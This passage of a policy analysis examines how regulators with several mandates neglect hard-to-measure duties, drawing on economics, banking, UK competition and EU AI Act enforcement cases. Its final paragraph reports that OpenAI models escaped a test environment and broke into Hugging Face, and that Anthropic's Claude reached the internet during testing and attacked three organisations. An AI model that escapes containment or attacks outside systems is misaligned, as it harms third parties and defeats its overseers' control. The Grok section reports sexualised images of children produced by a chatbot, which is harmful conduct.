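The last term is the cost to the agent of an income that depends on luck. The agent works on each task until one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns, so αᵢ = Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the marginal cost of effort on task i. The principal then chooses the rewards that maximize the joint gain, B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα.

Suppose there are two tasks and nobody can measure performance on task 2. As long as the agent does some of both, the best reward for task 1 is:

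α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of it. C₁₂ matters most here because it measures how much harder one task gets as the agent does more of the other. If it is positive, the tasks compete for the agent's time.

The best reward for task 1, which can be measured, depends on how it interacts with task 2, which can't. For example, take B₁ = B₂ = 10 and C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, and let the measurement of task 1 be perfect, so the denominator is 1. If the tasks don't affect each other (C₁₂ = 0), the best reward is 10, the full value of the work. If they compete moderately (C₁₂ = 0.5), it falls to 5, and if they compete strongly (C₁₂ = 0.9), it falls to 1. If work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ = −0.5), it rises to 15.

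When the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task, and the agent cares only about total effort, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no performance reward, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. Any reward for the measured task would draw all the effort to it.

### An agency with 100 staff-weeks

Suppose a regulator has 100 staff-weeks to divide between answering complaints and inspecting systems that nobody has complained about. Parliament gets an annual count of the complaints answered, but nobody can count the harm that the inspections prevented. Let x be the weeks spent on complaints and y the weeks spent on inspections, and let the public benefit be 10√x + 10√y. The square roots mean that each extra week on a task adds less than the one before. An even split gives the largest public benefit, about 141.

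If the agency gets three times as much credit for a unit of benefit from complaints as for one from inspections, it maximises 3√x + √y, where x and y are the weeks of staff time spent on complaints and inspections. It therefore spends nine times as much staff time on complaints, or 90 weeks compared with 10 on inspections.

| Situation | Weeks on complaints | Weeks on inspections | Public benefit |
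|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for both | 50 | 50 | 141 |
| Complaints earn twice the credit | 80 | 20 | 134 |
| Complaints earn three times the credit | 90 | 10 | 126 |
| Only complaints earn credit | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Rewards might also make the staff work harder. But even if they worked 120 weeks instead of 100, still split nine to one, the public benefit would be 139, slightly less than from an even split of 100 weeks, without counting the cost of the extra work.

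The total also does not show who bears the loss. With 90 weeks on complaints, public benefit falls by only about a tenth, but inspections lose four-fifths of their staff time. If the two tasks fall under different laws, nearly all of the loss falls on the people protected by the neglected law.

### Which tasks belong together?

If the principal can divide the work between two agents, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving one agent the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest. The principal can then reward the first agent strongly without drawing effort away from other tasks, while the second gets weaker rewards and a lighter workload. They also found that each task should belong to only one agent. When the principal cannot separate the tasks, it can restrict what the agent does instead of rewarding performance. They use this to explain rigid rules in bureaucracies.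 A legislature does much the same when it reserves ten posts for inspections.

Officials rarely get bonuses, so career concerns may better explain what motivates them. In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998), officials work to impress the people who will decide their careers. Having several missions weakens this motive, especially when outsiders aren't sure which missions the agency is really pursuing. Officials who specialise have stronger incentives. The model also implies that agencies with several missions get less autonomy.

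*Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) summarises a third approach as advice not to bundle conflicting tasks, such as arguing for and against the same decision, into one job. For the EDPS, this would mean separating the certification of a biometric system from any later investigation of it, because the two conflict. Holmstrom and Milgrom's grouping would instead keep certification with data protection complaints, since both are easy to count, and move inspections elsewhere.

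### Biber on agencies with several goals

The American law professor Eric Biber brought this literature to public administration. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), he argues that a goal is at risk when it is both hard to measure and interferes with a goal that is easier to measure. An agency may well look after a hard-to-measure goal if doing so helps it with its main work.

Biber's mechanism can operate even if the agency is neither lazy nor captured by industry and wants exactly what the legislature wants. The legislature can't be sure of the agency's aims, so it watches results, and the agency favors work whose results it can show. The FDA, the American drug regulator, is an example of an agency with two goals, since it has to approve useful medicines quickly and keep dangerous ones off the market. The US Forest Service had to produce timber and preserve wilderness. As timber became more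 valuable, the Service increasingly reopened areas it had earlier closed to commercial logging. In 1964 Congress reserved to itself the power to designate wilderness.

Biber concedes that the theory fits public bodies less well than firms. Legislators cannot tie an agency's pay to each result. They can hold unpleasant hearings, cut or raise its budget, or change its powers, but all of this takes time, and they delegated the work to save time.

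Biber calls splitting the agency the most common recommendation in this literature, but it has limits. A new agency still has to follow laws that bind every public body, such as freedom of information laws. Some goals also concern the same object. Biber argues that it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on one piece of land, because another body would have to coordinate them and would face the original problem again. An AI system that processes personal data is like that land, because one change to its training data can affect compliance with both laws.

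Requiring agencies to hire people with different expertise may work better. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required American federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major projects, and many agencies had to recruit biologists and other specialists to do so. Those recruits brought their own professional priorities, and Biber cites evidence that they changed how some agencies made decisions. Article 70 of the AI Act similarly requires staff with knowledge of fundamental rights as well as of AI technology and product standards.

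### What the models leave out

Holmstrom and Milgrom listed the weaknesses of their results on grouping tasks. They assumed that tasks are small, that the principal can combine them in any way, that measurement errors are independent, and that agents never rotate between jobs. Most importantly, they assumed that every task competes equally for the agent's attention, which rules out tasks that help each other.

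That assumption matters a great deal for AI supervision, where people who understand the systems are scarce. Suppose in the example above that staff learn how the systems fail by handling complaints, so each week spent on complaints also produces what 0.3 weeks of inspection would have found. The agency, which still earns three times the credit for complaints, now puts all 100 weeks into them. It assigns no staff to inspections but still gets the equivalent of 30 weeks of inspection. The public benefit is 155, compared with 141 for two separate agencies with 50 weeks each and no shared learning. The combined agency produces more public benefit than the separate ones if each week spent on complaints yields the equivalent of more than about 0.17 weeks of inspection.

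The spillover figure is invented, and two separate agencies could share some of what they learn. People protected by the inspection mandate are still worse off, with the equivalent of 30 weeks instead of 50. The models also omit the courts. If people can sue a regulator for ignoring their complaints, it has a reason to handle them that doesn't depend on credit or budgets.

### Central banks that also supervise banks

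Double mandates have the longest history in banking, where many central banks both set interest rates and supervise commercial banks. Higher rates restrain inflation but make it harder for borrowers to repay their loans, which can weaken banks. A central bank worried about weak banks could therefore keep rates too low. It could also supervise banks more leniently when its own rate increases are hurting them.

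Goodhart and Schoenmaker (1993), in *Institutional Separation Between Supervisory and Monetary Agencies*, examined whether giving one agency both monetary policy and bank supervision changes how countries deal with failing banks. They collected 90 bank failures in 22 countries, mostly from the 1980s and early 1990s, using reports from a rating agency, the Financial Times and the Economist. The authorities rescued 62 of the banks in some way and liquidated 28. In 31 cases, the central bank appears to have also been the supervisor.

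| Method | Central bank also supervised (31 cases) | Separate supervisor (59 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency aid or new capital | 5 (16%) | 14 (24%) |
| Takeover by other banks | 16 (52%) | 24 (41%) |
| Special administration or fund | 4 (13%) | 14 (24%) |
| Liquidation | 10 (32%) | 18 (31%) |

*Some failures involved two methods, so the columns add up to more than the number of cases.*

On these numbers, a central bank with both jobs was no more reluctant to close a bank than a separate supervisor was. It arranged takeovers more often, but a difference of this size in a small sample could easily be due to chance. The survey covers only banks that failed, so it can't show whether one arrangement allowed fewer failures. The authors admit that it also misses many small American bank failures.

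They did find cases where people believed that concern for banks had held interest rates down, including American policy during the savings and loan crisis. Such influence is very hard to prove, though, because the argument takes place inside one institution. In Britain, they thought, political pressure on interest rates had mattered far more. They also gave an example of separation going wrong, in which Denmark's central bank lent money to a struggling bank and the supervisory agency then closed it, apparently without consulting the central bank.

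Their remarks on reputation come closest to the theory of crowding out. The public blames a supervisor for the crises that happen and hardly notices the ones it prevents. A central bank therefore gets no credit for successful supervision, just as inspections earn none in the staff-weeks example. After a collapse, its officials spend much of their time on damage control.

Goodhart and Schoenmaker extended the survey to 104 bank failures in the published article, *Should the Functions of Monetary Policy and Banking Supervision Be Separated?* (1995). They saw a trend towards rescuing banks with taxpayers' money and concluded that this strengthens the case for giving supervision to a government agency. That argument is about who answers for public money, and it would hold even if monetary policy and supervision never distracted from each other.

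Vasso Ioannidou (2005), in *Does Monetary Policy Affect the Central Bank's Role in Bank Supervision?*, had a better test. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) all supervised American commercial banks, but only the Federal Reserve also set interest rates. Ioannidou compared when each agency took formal action against banks. When monetary policy tightened, the Federal Reserve became less strict, while the other two did not change. Since all three worked in the same economy, a general downturn is unlikely to explain the difference.

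Ioannidou provides the clearest evidence that one mandate can alter the performance of another. The suggested explanation is that the Federal Reserve may have been compensating banks for the pressure of higher rates, not that it was short of staff. One could defend compensating banks this way as sensible coordination, although the law on bank safety doesn't become less strict when rates go up.

Joe Peek, Eric Rosengren and Geoffrey Tootell (1999), in *Is Bank Supervision Central to Central Banking?*, looked for a benefit instead. American examiners give each bank a confidential rating from 1, the best, to 5. The researchers found that the share of banking assets held by banks rated 5 improved forecasts of inflation and unemployment, even when added to the forecasts of private firms. They also found signs that the Federal Reserve's policymakers used such information. So the supervisory work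 made the central bank better at monetary policy. The multitask model of grouping leaves out this kind of spillover, although a separate supervisor could in principle have passed the ratings on.

Later work on monetary policy and bank supervision generally favours combining them or finds little difference. In *Should Monetary Policy be Separated From Banking Supervision?*, a note for the European Parliament, Whelan (2012) called the arguments for separation weak. *The architecture of supervision* (2019) found, across a large set of countries, that combined structures had no stronger association with price or financial instability than separate ones, though it calls this evidence only suggestive. The European Central Bank holds both mandates, with separation rules between them. Cross-country averages can hide neglect of a smaller task, however. Bank safety and stable prices are both large,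 visible goals, so neither resembles the weaker partner in Biber's theory.

### Consumer protection under American bank supervisors

Before 2011, the agencies that supervised American banks for safety also enforced most of the laws that protect the banks' customers. A penalty fee or an overpriced mortgage harms the customer but raises the bank's profits, at least for a few years, and profits make a bank look safe. An examiner concerned with the bank's safety therefore had little reason to object. Bank failures were also easy to count, but there was no comparable count of families who had taken out the wrong loan.

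The main evidence against the old arrangement comes from mortgage regulation. In 1994 Congress instructed the Federal Reserve to prohibit unfair and deceptive mortgage lending. The Fed tightened the rules for a narrow class of expensive loans in 2001, but adopted broad rules for the subprime market only in July 2008, after that market had collapsed. In 2004 the OCC declared that many state laws against predatory lending did not apply to the national banks it supervised. In *Unsafe at Any Rate* (2007), Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, proposed a separate agency for consumer credit. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which opened in July 2011. Britain later split its financial regulator too.

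One serious reply from critics of the new bureau was that the old arrangement had failed for a different reason. Edward Gramlich, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, pointed out in 2007 that about half of subprime mortgages came from lenders that no federal bank supervisor examined. Better-motivated examiners would not have reached those firms. The gap in supervision explains a lot of the bad lending, but not why the Federal Reserve was slow to write rules, since its rules could cover lenders it didn't supervise.

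The other reply, from John Dugan, who headed the OCC, was about expertise. He argued in 2009 that safety and consumer protection belong together because an examiner who reads a bank's loan files sees both problems at once. Dugan was defending his own agency's powers, but his point is sound. A loan that the customer can't repay is also bad for the bank, as the subprime losses showed.

Congress accepted part of this argument. The bureau examines only banks with more than $10 billion in assets, while smaller banks stay with their safety supervisors. A council of financial regulators can also block the bureau's rules, by a two-thirds vote, if they endanger the safety of the banking system. Opponents can also attack a single-purpose agency without touching anything else, a weakness the models leave out. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff, which would have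 been much harder to do to a consumer division inside the Federal Reserve.

### A bank supervisor and a credit-scoring model

Under the AI Act, financial supervisors such as BaFin will have to check models that score private individuals for credit, both for accuracy and for bias in the training data. Banking supervisors already care about accuracy because bad predictions lead to bad loans, but fairness to applicants is a newer concern for them.

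Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and 900 of them would repay it. Of those 900, 750 belong to an ethnic majority and 150 to a minority. The bank can choose between two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to people who will default | 20 | 24 |
| Losses, at €5,000 per default | €100,000 | €120,000 |
| Good majority applicants refused | 60 of 750 (8%) | 75 of 750 (10%) |
| Good minority applicants refused | 30 of 150 (20%) | 18 of 150 (12%) |

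Model A makes fewer mistakes overall and costs the bank less, but it rejects good applicants from the minority two and a half times as often as good applicants from the majority. A supervisor who thinks first about the bank's losses will prefer A, and one who thinks first about discrimination will prefer B, or at least want to know why A treats the groups so differently.

The supervisor can measure defaults much better than fairness. Defaults appear in the bank's accounts within a few years, but the 30 refused minority applicants never got a loan, so nobody finds out that they would have repaid it. The example assumes the figures in the last two rows, but in practice the supervisor has to estimate them, often without knowing which applicants belong to which group. Fairness is therefore hard to measure and, in this example, costs the bank money, which meets both of Biber's conditions for neglect.

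The two goals don't always conflict. A model often does badly for a minority because the bank has little data on its members, and better data would reduce both the losses and the unfair refusals. A supervisor who already reviews a bank's models can find this problem more easily than an outsider could. The banking mandate probably helps reduce this kind of unfairness, and is more likely to hinder fairness when it would cost the bank money.

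The European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's national bank supervisors, compared the AI Act with banking law and reported in November 2025 that it had found no significant contradictions. That is reassuring for banks that fear incompatible rules, but a supervisor enforcing two compatible rules could still spend all its time on one of them.

BaFin's publications on AI have leaned towards its established work. Its December 2025 guidance covered the risks that AI creates for banks' IT systems. According to a summary by Technology's Legal Edge (2026), the German government's February 2026 draft of KI-MIG required BaFin to write its own cybersecurity testing guidelines for high-risk systems. The summary mentions no equivalent task on discrimination. BaFin did address discrimination by AI in banks and insurers in a 2024 article. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so there are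 no enforcement decisions from which to judge its priorities.

The same draft places a centre of AI expertise inside the Bundesnetzagentur for other authorities to draw on, which should help a supervisor like BaFin examine matters outside its usual competence. But it also treats a company's request to test a high-risk system in real conditions as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. Staff with too much to do will naturally handle those requests first and postpone inspections that have no deadline.

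Refused applicants have one other route, through a data protection authority. The Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR when lenders rely heavily on it. The authority can therefore examine the model even if the bank supervisor neglects it.

### Staffing at the EDPS

In its plan for 2026–2027, the EDPS calls dedicated staff, technical infrastructure and money a prerequisite for doing its new work of supervising hundreds of AI systems properly. The plan gives no headcount, but it lists the knowledge that the EDPS must build up, from data computing and cybersecurity to health and safety risks. Most of this goes well beyond its two decades of data protection work.

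Inspections will also compete for staff time with a good deal of voluntary activity. The EDPS wants to run its sandbox pilot, a network of AI contacts in the institutions and a research centre of excellence. It plans to work with UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the OECD, and it already sits in several sub-groups of the board that advises on the AI Act. All of this produces meetings and reports that look good in an annual review. Some of it, especially the sandbox, will make the inspectors better at their job, but other parts will mostly take them away from inspections.

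For now, a staff shortage at the EDPS would affect AI supervision before data protection. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, if the EDPS does not reply to a data protection complaint within three months, the complaint counts as rejected and the complainant can go to court. The AI Act also lets people complain and requires the authority to take their complaints into account, but it sets no such time limit.

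Certification will change the balance again once the high-risk duties apply. A vendor that needs a certificate for the Frontex cameras will ask about progress every week, because it can't deliver them without one. It will have no such reason to ask for an inspection two years later, and the travellers whom the software misidentifies are unlikely to press for one because they may not know the software exists. If the EDPS has too few people who can test face recognition, the theory predicts that certificates will come out on time and inspections will be late, unless inspections have their own budget.

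## Which of its laws should the regulator use first?

Even a regulator with enough staff for both mandates must choose which law to use first when one act may breach two of its laws. Suppose again that the Frontex cameras misidentify dark-skinned travellers. The EDPS can treat this as a misuse of inaccurate personal data or as a defect under the AI Act. It may pursue both, but the first case will often settle what happens to the cameras, and limits on re-using evidence and combining fines make a second case harder.

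| | Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the EDPS has to show | Frontex uses inaccurate data about travellers | The software does not meet the Act's requirements on accuracy or training data |
| Who has to obey its orders | Frontex | Frontex and the vendor |
| Strongest order | Ban on the processing | Withdrawal of the system |
| Largest fine on Frontex | €50,000 per breach, and only if it ignores an order | €750,000, without any earlier order |

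A ban under data protection law could stop the cameras within days, but the vendor could keep selling the software to national police forces. An order under the AI Act binds the vendor, but the EDPS would first have to test the software properly, and the order would not correct the record of a traveller whom officers wrongly stopped. The ban is therefore better for travellers at the border, but an AI Act order would do more for people elsewhere.

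Frontex could challenge either decision before the EU courts. In other systems, rights of appeal also differ between laws, and the difference can determine which law a regulator prefers. Britain has the longest record of this.

### Britain's duty to consider competition law

Under a UK arrangement called concurrency, eight sector regulators can enforce competition law in their own sectors alongside the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). They include Ofcom for communications, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the energy regulator Ofgem. If a telecoms company keeps rivals out of its underground ducts, Ofcom may be able to enforce an access rule it wrote for that company in advance. It can also try to prove that the company abused a dominant position, which the Competition Act 1998 prohibits.

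A cautious legal department will prefer enforcing Ofcom's own access rule to bringing an abuse case. To enforce the rule, Ofcom only has to show that the company broke it. In an abuse case, Ofcom has to define the market, prove dominance and explain the harm to competition, which often takes several years. The company can then appeal to a specialist tribunal, which reconsiders the merits of the decision. Since 2017 the same tribunal has reviewed Ofcom's telecoms decisions much more lightly, asking roughly whether Ofcom acted lawfully and rationally.

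Parliament tried to correct for this in the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013. Before the reform, an energy regulator could not enforce a licence condition if it was satisfied that competition law was the better route, but it did not have to consider the question. Since April 2014 the sector regulators have had to consider it before they enforce, and must not use their sector powers if competition law is more appropriate. The FCA received a similar duty along with its competition powers in 2015. The CMA can also take over a regulator's case until the regulator issues a statement of objections, the formal list of charges. It had never done so by the time it published its ten-year review of the reform, *Review of the competition concurrency arrangements* (2024).

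The duty covers enforcing existing rules but not writing new ones, which leaves a large gap. In 2021 Ofcom found that BT had market power over the ducts and poles that carry telephone and broadband lines. It considered relying on the Competition Act but decided that rules set in advance would work faster and give more certainty to companies investing in rival networks. BT's subsidiary Openreach now has to let competitors use its ducts and poles at controlled prices. That was probably the right decision, since BT's market power was not going to disappear, but the rule leaves little need for competition cases about the ducts.

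### How many competition cases the regulators brought

The sector regulators made two decisions finding a breach of competition law in the ten years before the reform and eight in the ten years after it, which the CMA counts as an improvement.

Ofcom made three of the eight decisions. It fined Royal Mail £50 million in 2018 over price changes that penalised a rival, and in 2019 it decided a smaller case about Royal Mail and a parcel reseller. In 2022 it fined the radio maker Sepura £1.5 million for exchanging price information with a competitor. The FCA made two, one against asset managers who shared their bidding plans (2019) and one against money transfer shops in Glasgow that fixed prices (2023). The Payment Systems Regulator, Ofgem and the aviation regulator made one each.

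The FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator had no competition powers before 2015, so their three decisions are weak evidence of the duty's effect. The six regulators that held the powers throughout went from two decisions to five, or one every two years for all six combined.

The CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026) has yearly figures for all the regulated sectors together, including cases that the CMA itself brought there:

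| Year to 31 March | Opened | Breach found | Closed with binding commitments | Closed without full resolution | Sector powers used instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2026 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **24** | **9** | **8** | **8** | **3** |

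The last column counts decisions to use sector powers where competition powers were also available. There were only three in seven years, probably because regulators make most of these choices long before there is a case to record, rather than because they almost always give competition law priority. An official who rewrites a rule or telephones a company does not think of it as choosing between two statutes.

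Between 2015 and 2024, outside its formal cases, the FCA sent financial firms 59 "on notice" letters, which ask for specific action on a competition concern, and 44 advisory letters. The FCA reports that many firms changed their behaviour faster than an investigation would have made them. But a letter creates no precedent, and customers who paid too much cannot base a damages claim on it.

In the year to March 2026, only the FCA and Ofgem used their Competition Act enforcement powers. Ofgem closed its one case by accepting commitments from a gas network. The FCA appears to hold seven of the eight cases still open at the end of that year, including new ones on Mastercard, Visa and PayPal. The eighth is the CMA's case about Google's advertising technology, and Ofcom had none.

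### Why they still preferred sector powers

Some respondents to the CMA's review blamed the regulators' incentives. A sector regulator has other goals that draw its attention away from competition, and it needs the companies' goodwill for its daily work. Its staff seldom run competition cases, so each one looks expensive and uncertain. If it thinks a whole market works badly, it can ask the CMA to investigate, but that gives another authority control over its sector. The CMA tends to leave a sector to its regulator.

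Lack of practice makes the problem worse over time. Although Ofgem has about 1,500 staff, it told the CMA that it struggled to keep enough competition specialists. Its investigators work on whatever cases it has, so the specialists get no practice when none of those cases concerns competition law. The next competition case then takes longer and may need outside lawyers, which gives the regulator another reason not to open it.

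A decision under financial rules can also come years sooner. In November 2014, before it had competition powers, the FCA fined five banks £1.1 billion for failing to control currency traders who shared client information in chat rooms. It had to prove that the banks' controls were poor, not that they had formed a cartel. Four and a half years later, in May 2019, the European Commission made the more serious finding of a cartel in the same market and fined a partly different group of five banks €1.07 billion.

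A case from January 2026 is less comfortable because the regulators that decided not to prioritise an investigation also wanted the scheme in question to succeed. British payment companies were developing a shared price for a new kind of recurring bank payment. A competition authority would normally question competitors who agree a price together. The FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator, which were helping to introduce the payments and had worked closely with the industry on the pricing, announced that they would not prioritise an investigation. The CMA started from the view that the two regulators were better placed to judge, and took the same position. They had reasons, since the payments could lower costs and new legislation was on the way.

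The CMA nevertheless concluded that there would be less enforcement without concurrency, because sector regulators notice problems that a general authority would miss and pursue cases that a general authority would never choose. This is plausible, though the CMA leads these arrangements and based its review on 13 written responses and some meetings. It also argued that the number of cases is a poor measure, since a good access rule may do more than a fine. That is a fair point, but it also means that the figures cannot prove that the duty succeeded. The duty made regulators consider competition law, but they could still decide that something else was more appropriate.

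### The Dutch merger

On 1 April 2013 the Netherlands ended the rivalry between its competition authority, its post and telecoms regulator and its consumer authority by merging them into the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM). The government wanted to save money as well as regulate better. The ACM starts with a problem in a market and then picks the law that solves it, so it makes internally a choice that involves two organisations in Britain.

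The ACM's cases show how much the thresholds matter. It used competition law against Apple for requiring dating apps to use Apple's own payment system. It opened its investigation in 2019, ordered Apple to change its terms in 2021 and then collected €50 million in penalties when Apple did not comply. It used consumer law against Epic Games for pressing children to buy things in Fortnite, and fined the company €1.1 million in 2024. Under consumer law, the ACM did not have to prove that Epic dominated a market.

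The ACM has also switched from one law to another while pursuing the same goal. In 2018 it used telecoms law to make KPN and VodafoneZiggo open their networks to rivals. A court annulled that decision in March 2020 because the ACM had not adequately shown that the two companies held a dominant position together. The ACM began to study the market again, and in 2022 KPN and its fibre joint venture offered commitments to give rivals better access, which the ACM made binding under competition law. Rivals got much of what the annulled decision would have given them, and no court had to rule on dominance. Two separate authorities would have found that harder to arrange. However, a company might understandably feel that winning in court had made little difference.

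The consultancy KWINK groep evaluated the ACM for the government in 2015 and was broadly positive, but the authority was then only two years old, and nobody could observe what its three predecessors would have done had they stayed separate. A 2014 law had also simplified the predecessors' different procedures, so any later improvement may be due as much to that law as to the merger. The Dutch experience is therefore good evidence that one body can choose among three laws, but only weak evidence that it chooses better than separate regulators would.

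### Leverage at the Federal Communications Commission

Choosing the more convenient law is normal. It becomes a problem when the regulator uses one power to obtain what another power does not allow, a practice called leverage. The best-known examples come from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters and telecoms companies.

When a company that holds FCC licences changes owner, the FCC must decide whether the transfer serves the public interest. The companies have to convince the FCC that it does, whereas the Justice Department, which reviews the same mergers under antitrust law, has to convince a court that a deal would harm competition. If the commissioners have doubts, they can send the deal to a hearing, and few buyers can keep their financing in place that long. Companies therefore offer promises, which the FCC writes into its approval.

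When Comcast wanted to buy NBC Universal in 2011, it promised to follow the FCC's open internet rules until 2018, even if a court struck them down. A court struck down most of them in 2014, and for a while Comcast had to obey rules that no longer bound its competitors.

The FCC under Brendan Carr, whom President Trump made chairman in January 2025, used the same method for different ends. In May 2025 Verizon told the FCC that it would end its diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, and the next day the agency approved its $20 billion purchase of Frontier. In July the FCC approved Skydance's takeover of Paramount, which owns the broadcaster CBS. Skydance had promised to have no such programmes, to reflect a range of political viewpoints, and to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to receive complaints of bias. Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, voted against the deal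 and objected to government control over newsroom decisions. The Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor broadcasters, so it probably could not have ordered CBS to hire an ombudsman.

Carr's defence is that Congress told the FCC to judge the public interest, which is deliberately wider than competition. That argument is strong, and Democratic majorities read the public interest just as widely when they asked for cheap broadband. He also regards the diversity programmes as discrimination, which FCC rules on equal employment already prohibit. This would be a stronger argument if the FCC had found that Verizon broke those rules. His third argument is that the companies made the promises themselves, but each did so while waiting for an approval worth billions.

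Courts rarely consider any of this, because a company whose merger has been approved seldom sues over the conditions. When Charter accepted conditions on its 2016 purchase of Time Warner Cable, a think tank and some customers sued instead. In 2020 the court struck down two of the conditions and held that the customers had no right to challenge the others.

### The first point of entry for AI inside platforms

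The European Commission must choose which law to use first whenever an AI system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Under recital 32 of the July 2026 amendment, the "first point of entry" is the risk assessment, countermeasures and audit that the Digital Services Act requires of the platform. The officials who review these may ask the AI Office for its opinion, including on whether the system breaks one of the AI Act's prohibitions. The AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

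British regulators have to ask which law is more appropriate, whereas recital 32 sets the order in which to use the laws. The recital is also weaker than the British duty, because a recital explains a law and cannot override its articles. If the AI Office opened an AI Act case without waiting for the risk assessment, the company could complain about inconsistency but would struggle to get the case annulled. A recital in the original AI Act gave platforms more reassurance. It presumed that an AI system covered by the Digital Services Act's risk rules met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant new risks appeared.

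Starting with the platform's own assessment works only if the platform assesses the AI. None of the three annual risk reports from X, Elon Musk's social network, mentioned Grok, the chatbot built into the network (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*). One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. In late 2025 and early 2026, users used Grok to undress people in photographs, and it produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children.

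### Which law the Commission used on Grok

The Commission used the Digital Services Act when it opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026 into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk report before launching Grok's functions on X. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, names Articles 34 and 35, which contain the duties that recital 32 now puts first. The case was still open in early December 2026.

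The Commission hardly had a choice in January, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models and the AI Act's prohibition on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material both came later. If Grok produced such images today, the Commission could choose between two quite different cases:

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did X assess and reduce the risk properly? | Could the system foreseeably and repeatedly make such images, without adequate safeguards? |
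| Company responsible | The platform | The provider of the AI system, and anyone who uses it for that purpose |
| Systems covered | Those that belong to a very large platform or search engine | Any AI system |
| Highest fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million |

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the new prohibition when it had not finished enforcing the old law. Her doubt is reasonable in X's case, because she argues convincingly that Grok is either part of the network or a related system that X had to assess. But most "nudify" apps are far too small for the Commission to supervise under the Digital Services Act, so the prohibition fills a gap for them.

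The Digital Services Act is also slow to enforce. The Commission's first fine under it, €120 million against X for matters including its blue checkmarks, followed a two-year investigation. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and the US Justice Department applied in September to support X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). In April 2024 the Commission opened a case against Meta over scam advertisements, some with AI-generated celebrities (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*), and by December 2026 it had reached only preliminary findings. It has also used the Act against an algorithm inside a platform. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objects to the "rabbit hole" effect of TikTok's recommendations. These cases at least give officials some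 practice, whereas nobody has yet taken an AI Act case against a platform from beginning to end.

### Could the Commission use leverage?

The Commission has less leverage than the FCC because platforms don't need its permission to launch a chatbot. But it can make companies' commitments binding under both laws. Suppose X, facing a fine of up to 6% of its turnover under the Digital Services Act, offered to document and test Grok as if it were a high-risk system. The Commission would have used the Digital Services Act to obtain an obligation that the AI Act does not place on general chatbots.

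That might still be legitimate, because the Digital Services Act requires effective measures against risks, and thorough testing may be one. A promise unrelated to the risk under investigation, such as a promise to buy European computing capacity, would be American-style leverage.

Recital 33 of the amendment contains a partial safeguard. Where the AI Act sets specific conditions for one of the AI Office's powers, such as on-site inspections, the Office may not avoid those conditions by using a more general power. The recital covers powers within the AI Act and does not mention using one law to apply pressure under another. EU courts can annul a decision for misuse of powers if an authority used a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. A company that offered the commitments itself is unlikely to bring that case, for the same reason that Verizon didn't sue the FCC.

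### ChatGPT, OpenAI and Anthropic

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold (Rijo, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). The Commission counts ChatGPT as a search engine because it answers users' queries, including by searching the web (Xinhua, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements*, 2026).

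The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. OpenAI must then assess ChatGPT's effects on elections, minors, users' mental health and similar matters. The AI Office was already responsible for ChatGPT because OpenAI built it on its own model. From January, the Commission will therefore have two laws to choose from if, say, ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to a suicidal teenager. Recital 32 points to the Digital Services Act.

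The other pending matter falls under the AI Act. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called the matter an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson said in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

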